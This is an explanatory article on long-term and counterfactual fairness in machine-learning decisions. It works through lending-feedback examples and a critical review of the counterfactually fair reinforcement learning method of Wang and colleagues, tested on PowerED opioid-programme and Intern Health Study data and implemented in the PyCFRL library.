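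When the equations are unknown, an analyst must estimate the effect of a new rule from records made under an old one. A simple average of those records gives a biased answer. If the old bank never lent below a score of 700, its records contain no loans at 650, and an analyst needs causal assumptions to estimate how such loans would have turned out. Creager and colleagues report that modelling the causal structure improved such estimates in their experiments.

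They also use their framework to describe a model by Hashimoto and colleagues in which people leave a service that works badly for them. Suppose a speech recognizer is right 90 per cent of the time for 80 majority users and 60 per cent of the time for 20 minority users, so its overall accuracy is 84 per cent. If half the minority users stop using it, overall accuracy rises to about 87 per cent, and a company that tracked only that figure would think the product had improved.

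### Rules designed for the long run

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this research and concludes that off-the-shelf fairness methods may not achieve long-term fairness. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) warns that ignoring how decisions affect people can increase inequality even if the designers considered fairness.

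Much of the newer work uses reinforcement learning. In the loan simulation of *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding a familiar fairness criterion to the reward did not necessarily achieve long-term fairness, and training for long-term fairness alone did not guarantee fairness at each step. The paper's method trains for long-term fairness and separately reverses decisions made with low confidence when the opposite decision would be fairer in the short term.

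Papers from 2025 and 2026 increasingly define fairness by what happens to people rather than by who gets the loan. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) aims for equal qualification between groups, splits the qualification gap into causal components, and tests its method in the lending environment of D'Amour and colleagues. It also lets people's qualifications change for reasons unrelated to the bank, so the bank is not responsible for every change in the gap.

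*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) instead limits the difference between the groups' average scores. It proves that simple strategies that put improving people's scores first do nearly as well for the decision-maker as the best unconstrained strategy. If this holds outside the model, a bank could pursue long-term equality without giving up much profit.

Organizations often lack the information these methods need. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, existing reinforcement learning methods for this purpose work when the decision-maker knows how decisions change the population, or can make some decisions at random while learning. But a bank may be unwilling to lend at random, and a court could hardly justify random sentences.

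People may also respond to the decision rule. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* cites a 2024 study by Xie and Zhang in which people adapted their data to the current model, and repeated retraining could produce a long-term disparity even though every version of the model satisfied a fairness criterion. But feedback can also make fairness easier to achieve. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* cites a result by Somerstep and colleagues that fairness criteria that normally conflict can become compatible once decisions change the population.

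### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

The lending example shows how sensitive such results are to their assumptions. The next table shows the average change for the same disadvantaged group under two other assumptions. In one, a borrower who defaults loses 75 points instead of 150. In the other, a borrower who defaults still loses 150 points, but everyone who is refused loses 20, perhaps because they turn to a worse lender.

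| Share of group with a loan | Original assumptions | Default costs 75 points | Refusal costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +12 | −5.5 |
| 40% | +12 | +18 | 0 |
| 60% | +9 | +21 | +1 |
| 80% | +1.5 | +21 | −2.5 |
| 100% | −10.5 | +18 | −10.5 |

With the smaller penalty, no lending rate lowers the group's average score, so demographic parity can't lower it either. If refusal lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, the profit-maximizing bank harms the group by lending only to the top fifth, and a common lending rate of 60 per cent would be better.

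Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume refusal is harmless on average, and explain how to change this. Creager and colleagues also question this assumption, since being refused a loan could itself cause financial problems. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) calculate where people's qualifications eventually settle, and find that a fixed fairness constraint can either promote equality or worsen disparities, depending on how qualifications change in response to decisions.

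The choice of goal also matters, and *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) emphasizes its profound effects on long-run inequality. A simulation can therefore show that a rule may fail and why, but predicting the rule's effects in a particular city or bank requires measurements from there.

*FairSense* (2025) partly helps developers who lack such measurements. It simulates a lending system's feedback loop on credit-score data and records the largest increase in the demographic parity gap, along with the bank's profit. It then varies the assumptions to see which ones affect the result most, a method called sensitivity analysis. In the example, this would show the bank that it needs to find out what happens to people it refuses.

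### When a single-stage check is enough

Single-stage metrics are still useful in some cases. If a university awards a prize once and the award doesn't affect later decisions, only the acceptance rates need comparing. Where several stages lead to one outcome and nobody's situation changes along the way, a developer can still use Fairlearn or AIF360 by entering each person's final result as a single decision. An employer can also check equal opportunity separately at each of two stages, provided the first check covers the applicants who would do the job well and the second covers those of them who passed the first stage.

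In the model of Liu and colleagues, a single loan is enough to cause the harm, so lending only once does not remove the problem of feedback. A bank can correctly report equal lending rates today, but to learn whether its loans help people, it has to track the later scores of borrowers and of the people it refused. Since neither package has an input for time, the bank would have to link those records itself.

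The period that matters may still be short. Liu and colleagues model only one step, partly because designers usually know when someone will next evaluate and perhaps redesign a system. Over much longer periods, they say, changes in the economy may matter more than who got a loan.

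## Counterfactually fair policies for repeated decisions, tested on simulated and patient data

A hospital that follows the same patients over time can test, for each decision, whether the patient would have received the same treatment had they belonged to another group. Wang and colleagues make this causal test a criterion for policies and propose a way to learn policies that come close to meeting it. They tried the method on records from PowerED, the 12-week opioid programme in which software chose each patient's treatment every week.

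### The same decision at every step

Let Z be a patient's sensitive attribute, S_t their state in week t (what the software knows about them that week, such as a pain report) and A_t the treatment that it chooses. The history h_t consists of Z, every state so far, and the past treatments and rewards. A policy is counterfactually fair if, in every week t,

P(A_t(z′) = a | h_t) = P(A_t(z) = a | h_t)

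for every treatment a and every value z′. Here z is the patient's real attribute, and A_t(z′) is the treatment the policy would choose if the attribute had been z′ from the start, with the same background factors and the same past treatments.

An example with two weeks and two groups shows what this involves. Suppose the state is a score for how well patients say they are coping, and the scores follow two equations:

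S₁ = U₁ + 2Z

S₂ = 0.5 S₁ + a + Z + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are background factors, and a is 1 if the patient gets a live call from a counsellor after the first report and 0 if not. People in group 1 report higher scores than equally troubled people in group 0, so software that relies on the scores will underestimate their need. One patient in group 1 reports a 5, gets a live call and then reports a 6. We can calculate the scores this patient would have reported in group 0 in three steps.

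1. In week one, 5 = U₁ + 2, so U₁ is 3. In group 0 the first score would have been 3.
2. In week two, 6 = 2.5 + 1 + 1 + U₂, so U₂ is 1.5.
3. With Z = 0, a first score of 3 and the same live call, the second score would have been 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 4.

If the software offers another live call to everyone who scores below 5, this patient does not get a call they would have received in group 0.

Correcting only one stage can fail here. A developer who looked only at week two might subtract the one-point direct effect of group and get 5 instead of 4, so the patient would still miss the call. The other point comes from week one, when group membership raised the first score by two points, and half of that increase carried over into the second score.

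### Why past treatments stay fixed

The live call after week one stays in the calculation even if the patient got it because of their group. A stricter criterion would let past treatments change too. Suppose the old software offered live calls only to group 1. If this patient had been in group 0, they would have had no call, and their second score would have been 3. Under the stricter criterion, a new policy would have to treat the patient the same with or without the call, although without it they would be coping less well and might need more help. An analyst would also have to work out what the old software would have done for each patient if they had been in the other group.

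Holding past treatments fixed avoids both problems, but the criterion then takes past discrimination as given. If the old software denied someone live calls for five weeks because of their ethnicity, the criterion doesn't require a counterfactually fair policy to make up for the missed calls, though the policy may offer more help in week six because the person is coping badly.

### Correcting the records before learning a policy

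Wang and colleagues make a policy fair by changing the data it uses. The documentation for PyCFRL, the Python library that implements their method, gives the example of two equally talented college applicants. The woman scores 1500 on an entrance test and the man scores 1550, because women in her community face discrimination. Either of them would have scored 1500 as a woman and 1550 as a man. If the college replaces each score with the pair (1500, 1550), the two applicants look the same, so it has no reason to prefer the man.

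For a sequence of decisions, the algorithm builds such a list for every patient in every week.

1. Fit a model that predicts a patient's next state from their attribute, current state and treatment, and another that predicts the reward.
2. In week one, measure how far each patient is from the average of their own group, and add that difference to the average of the other group.
3. In each later week, subtract the model's prediction from the patient's real state. The remainder is an estimate of the background factor.
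4. Predict the state again with the other attribute value, using last week's counterfactual state and the treatment that the patient really received, and add the background factor back.
5. Put the real and counterfactual states into one list, always in the same order of groups, and learn a policy from these lists with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The patient in the example has the list (4, 6) in week two, and would have the same list as a member of group 0. Any policy that uses only such lists is therefore counterfactually fair if the estimates are right. Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy of this kind can use the same rule every week, which makes it much easier to find.

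The algorithm also adjusts rewards, replacing each with an average over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the library, say this step is meant to improve the policy's results and isn't needed for fairness. Like FairAdapt, the causal method in AIF360, the software needs a person's sensitive attribute to make a decision.

### What the method assumes

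The algorithm depends on several assumptions about how patients' states develop. The first is additivity, meaning background factors raise or lower a state by the same amount regardless of the patient's group, earlier state or treatment. The equations for S₁ and S₂ have this form.

The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, such as a hidden cause that affects both the treatment and what happens next. This is more plausible in PowerED than in most medical records, because software chose the treatments from recorded data. But how patients came to enrol could still link group and background factors, as in the selection problem Fawkes and colleagues describe.

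The third is the Markov property, which means that next week's state depends on the past only through this week's state and treatment, along with the patient's attribute. A bad month then affects next week's state only to the extent that it shows in the latest report. The method also assumes that the same equations apply every week, so one model can be trained on data from all the weeks.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, relaxes the first assumption by matching ranks instead of adding differences. Suppose scores are spread evenly within 2 points of the expected score in group 1, but within 1 point in group 0. A patient in group 1 who scores 1 point above expectation is ahead of 75 per cent of comparable patients. In group 0 the same rank is half a point above expectation,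 so the new method adds half a point, whereas the additive method would add the whole point.

FairAdapt relies on the same assumption about ranks. The new method applies it week by week and leaves past treatments unchanged. It requires that each state depend on a single background factor, or on several that combine into one, and that a higher value of this factor always mean a higher state. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues say this is less plausible when a factor has opposite effects in different groups, as in the earlier example of assertiveness.

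### Results on simulated people

Both papers measure unfairness by how often a policy would choose a different action if the same person belonged to another group. The score runs from 0 (never) to 1 (at every step). A policy's "value" is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

An example in the 2025 preprint on PyCFRL uses 500 artificial people, ten steps and two possible actions.

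| Policy | Value | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −1.444 | 0 |
| All variables | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| All variables except the sensitive attribute | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Additive method of Wang and colleagues | 7.358 | 0.042 |

The method removed about nine tenths of the unfairness and lost about 12 per cent of the best policy's gain over random choice. Omitting the sensitive attribute didn't reduce the unfairness here. The unfairness scores come from a model fitted to the data, as they would for real patients.

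Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran a more demanding test, calculating the scores from the true equations. They trained each policy on between 100 and 2,000 simulated people over 20 steps, tested it on 10,000 more, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When background factors were additive, the two methods were about equally fair, and much fairer than omitting the attribute. When the factors were not additive, the older method was less fair and earned less reward than the new one, and its results varied a lot from run to run. The new method's unfairness was about 0.04 when trained on 500 or 1,000 people.

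The simulations also included two single-stage causal methods, which match ranks between groups separately in each week. This matching would work in the two-week example if the software had assigned live calls at random, because group membership would then raise everyone's second score by the same two points. The matching can fail when the effect of group membership depends on a patient's earlier state, as it did in these simulations.

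Further simulations violated the new method's assumptions to varying degrees. Unfairness stayed near 0.1 or rose slowly, and the method remained among the fairest. None of these simulations tested a simple reversal of a factor's effect in one group, the case most likely to make rank matching fail.

The simulations also measured demographic parity as the gap between groups at each step, averaged over the steps. The new method had the smallest gap of any policy except random choice. But none of the other policies was designed for demographic parity, so this doesn't show that the new method would have a smaller gap than a Fairlearn or AIF360 algorithm that was.

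### The PowerED patients

The PowerED data cover 207 patients. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 80 per cent of the patients and tested them on the rest, averaging over ten random runs. The results for ethnicity were:

| Policy | Unfairness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.39 | 56.87 |
| All variables except ethnicity | 0.21 | 57.00 |
| Additive method | 0.16 | 56.93 |

An unfairness of 0.39 means the policy would have chosen a different treatment in nearly five of the 12 weeks if the patient's ethnicity had been different. Omitting ethnicity reduces this to about two and a half weeks, and the method reduces it to about two. Most of the improvement therefore came from omitting ethnicity, which requires no causal model.

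That comparison matters because the software in the actual trial also left out sensitive attributes, according to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues. They reanalysed the same patients' data with 50 random runs, more methods and four attributes.

| Unfairness | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Omitting the attribute | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
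| Single-stage causal methods | 0.16–0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Additive method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Rank-matching method | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In this analysis, the additive method did no better for ethnicity than omitting the attribute (0.18 against 0.17). For sex, omitting the attribute was the fairest choice apart from random treatment. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that sex may be almost unrelated to the pain scores. If so, a causal correction has little to remove and adds its own estimation errors.

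The change in the ethnicity result may come partly from how the researchers measured unfairness. Nobody knows what a real patient would have reported as a member of another ethnic group, so both papers use a fitted model to fill in those reports and then estimate what the policy would have done. In the later analysis, that model had the same form of equations as the new method and was fitted to all 207 patients, which probably favours the new method. In both papers, the researchers' own method scored better for ethnicity on a model they had chosen.

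The test group was also small, at about 41 patients (a fifth of 207), and repeating the split many times reuses the same 207 people.

The values are weak evidence of how much reward a policy loses by being fair. In the later paper, the weekly reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported opioid risk score, and each week counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. With this discounting, a value of 57 corresponds to a steady reward of about 5.7 a week. In the ethnicity analysis, random treatment had a value of 56.92 and the policy with all variables had 57.26, a difference of about 0.03 points a week on the risk score. Values varied by more than that between runs. Making a policy fair seems to reduce the reward by almost nothing in these data, but by the same measure a learned policy gains almost nothing over choosing treatments at random. The values are also estimates from old records,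 because no new patients received treatment under any of the policies.

### Artificial patients and medical interns

Researchers can get around the missing counterfactuals by building a model of the PowerED data, using it to generate artificial patients, and treating the model as the truth. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did this with 1,000 patients for training and 10,000 for testing. For education, sex and age, their rank-matching method was the fairest apart from random treatment, scoring 0.10 to 0.11, where lower is fairer. Omitting the attribute gave scores of 0.12 to 0.17.

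The order was different for ethnicity. The single-stage methods scored 0.05 and 0.06, omitting ethnicity scored 0.08, rank matching 0.09 and the additive method 0.125. In the one test based on PowerED where the counterfactuals were known, the method of Wang and colleagues was therefore less fair with respect to ethnicity than a policy that omitted it. The artificial patients may not closely resemble the real ones, but this result and the second analysis both weaken the case that the method improved fairness between ethnic groups in PowerED.

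A larger dataset gave similar results. The Intern Health Study followed 1,565 American medical interns for 26 weeks. The decision each week was whether to send them a phone notification. The state included their steps, sleep and mood, the reward was the next week's mood score, and the sensitive attribute was sex. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues fitted the scoring model to a separate part of these data, which makes this a sounder test than the PowerED one. A policy with all variables scored 0.14, one without sex scored 0.07, and every causal method scored 0.05 or 0.06. The benefit was clearer with simulated interns, where the additive method scored 0.015 and the policy without sex scored 0.096.

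A developer can't tell in advance which of these cases applies. The causal correction helps most when the attribute strongly affects the recorded states and the data include enough people to estimate that effect. Otherwise its errors can outweigh the bias it removes.

Neither analysis of PowerED included an algorithm from Fairlearn or AIF360. The single-stage methods most closely resemble FairAdapt, but they match each week's ranks without accounting for earlier states or treatments. The results therefore don't show how well either package would have performed on these patients.

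### The PyCFRL package

PyCFRL makes the additive method available to other developers. The user supplies a table of each person's identifier, sensitive attribute, states, actions and rewards in chronological order. Fairlearn and AIF360 don't accept such a table for repeated decisions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues divide the library into five modules.

| Module | Function |
|---|---|
| reader | Loads and exports the records |
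| preprocessor | Estimates counterfactual states and rewards |
| agents | Learns a policy with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the long-run reward of each action |
| environment | Generates artificial people, or imitates the process behind real records |
| evaluation | Estimates a policy's value and unfairness |

A developer can also use the last module alone to audit a policy learned another way. When a dataset is small, the preprocessor can split it into parts and correct each part with a model fitted to the other parts, so that no person's record influences its own correction. In the 2025 preprint, a complete run with 500 people and ten steps took a little over six minutes on average.

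The library requires every record to have the same number of time steps. If some patients leave early, the developer has to drop or shorten records, which could distort the comparison if people in one group leave sooner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list support for records of different lengths as a future extension, along with non-additive background factors and links to widely used reinforcement learning libraries. The rank-matching method has its own published code.

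PyCFRL's PyPI page, for version 0.3.2, lists two more limits. The "lm" model type doesn't currently work, and most of the automatic tests check only the output's shape and data type, because neural networks give slightly different numbers each time. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that the estimated counterfactuals are right. Someone who plans to use the library on patients could first run it on artificial data that the environment module can generate from known equations.

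### Earlier and newer work on causally fair policies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Wang and colleagues were the first to study counterfactual fairness in reinforcement learning, and that PyCFRL is the first library to address it. Whether the claim about Wang and colleagues is true depends on how narrowly one reads it.

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) had already applied path-specific fairness to sequences of decisions. Policymakers, lawyers or the public choose which causal paths are unacceptable. The method then finds a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real data in which effects along those paths are zero, and learns decisions from it. The paper claims to be the first attempt to combine algorithmic fairness with policy learning, with one possible exception from 2017. But its constraints apply to average effects, so they do not require each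 individual's decision to stay the same in the counterfactual case.

Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues came closer in *Counterfactually Fair Dynamic Assignment* (2023), published two years before the work of Wang and colleagues. They studied how to assign police over time, using records they obtained from the City of Chicago through freedom-of-information requests. In a simulation, their counterfactually fair policy allocated limited resources almost optimally and did better than the alternatives.

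Zhang, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues that enforces a similar causal criterion in bandits, problems in which a system decides repeatedly and learns from the results, but one decision doesn't change the situation in which it makes the next. Many researchers count bandits as a simple form of reinforcement learning. Nilforoshan and colleagues had also shown how to compute the best counterfactually fair policy for a single decision. If the analyst knows the distribution of people and their counterfactuals, and that distribution has finitely many values, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve.

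The claim is therefore too broad if it means that nobody had studied counterfactually fair decisions over time. It is easier to defend for the specific problem in PowerED, where a policy learns from old records, each treatment affects the patient's next state, and the criterion applies to every individual at every step. The claim about the library looks safer, since Mashiat and colleagues, for instance, planned to release a dataset and a visualization tool rather than a library.

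Newer work also covers what happens to people after the decision. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* separates a policy's direct, delayed and spurious effects on the long-term gap between groups. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) is about when a policy for a single decision can both treat people equally and give them equal results.

Suppose two groups of patients differ only in their average health scores. Group 0 averages 5 without a live call and 7 with one, while group 1 averages 4 without and 7 with. If everyone has the same chance p of a call, the groups average 5 + 2p and 4 + 3p. These are equal only when p is 1, so the hospital would have to call everybody. If group 1 reached only 6 with a call, its average would be 4 + 2p, always one point lower than group 0's, and no policy could give everyone the same chance of a call and both groups the same average score.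 *Double Fairness Policy Learning* proves more generally that a policy with both properties is either essentially unique or does not exist, and proposes looking for the best compromise when it does not exist. A policy that passes the test of Wang and colleagues, by giving every patient the treatment they would have received in the other group, can therefore still leave one group in worse health.
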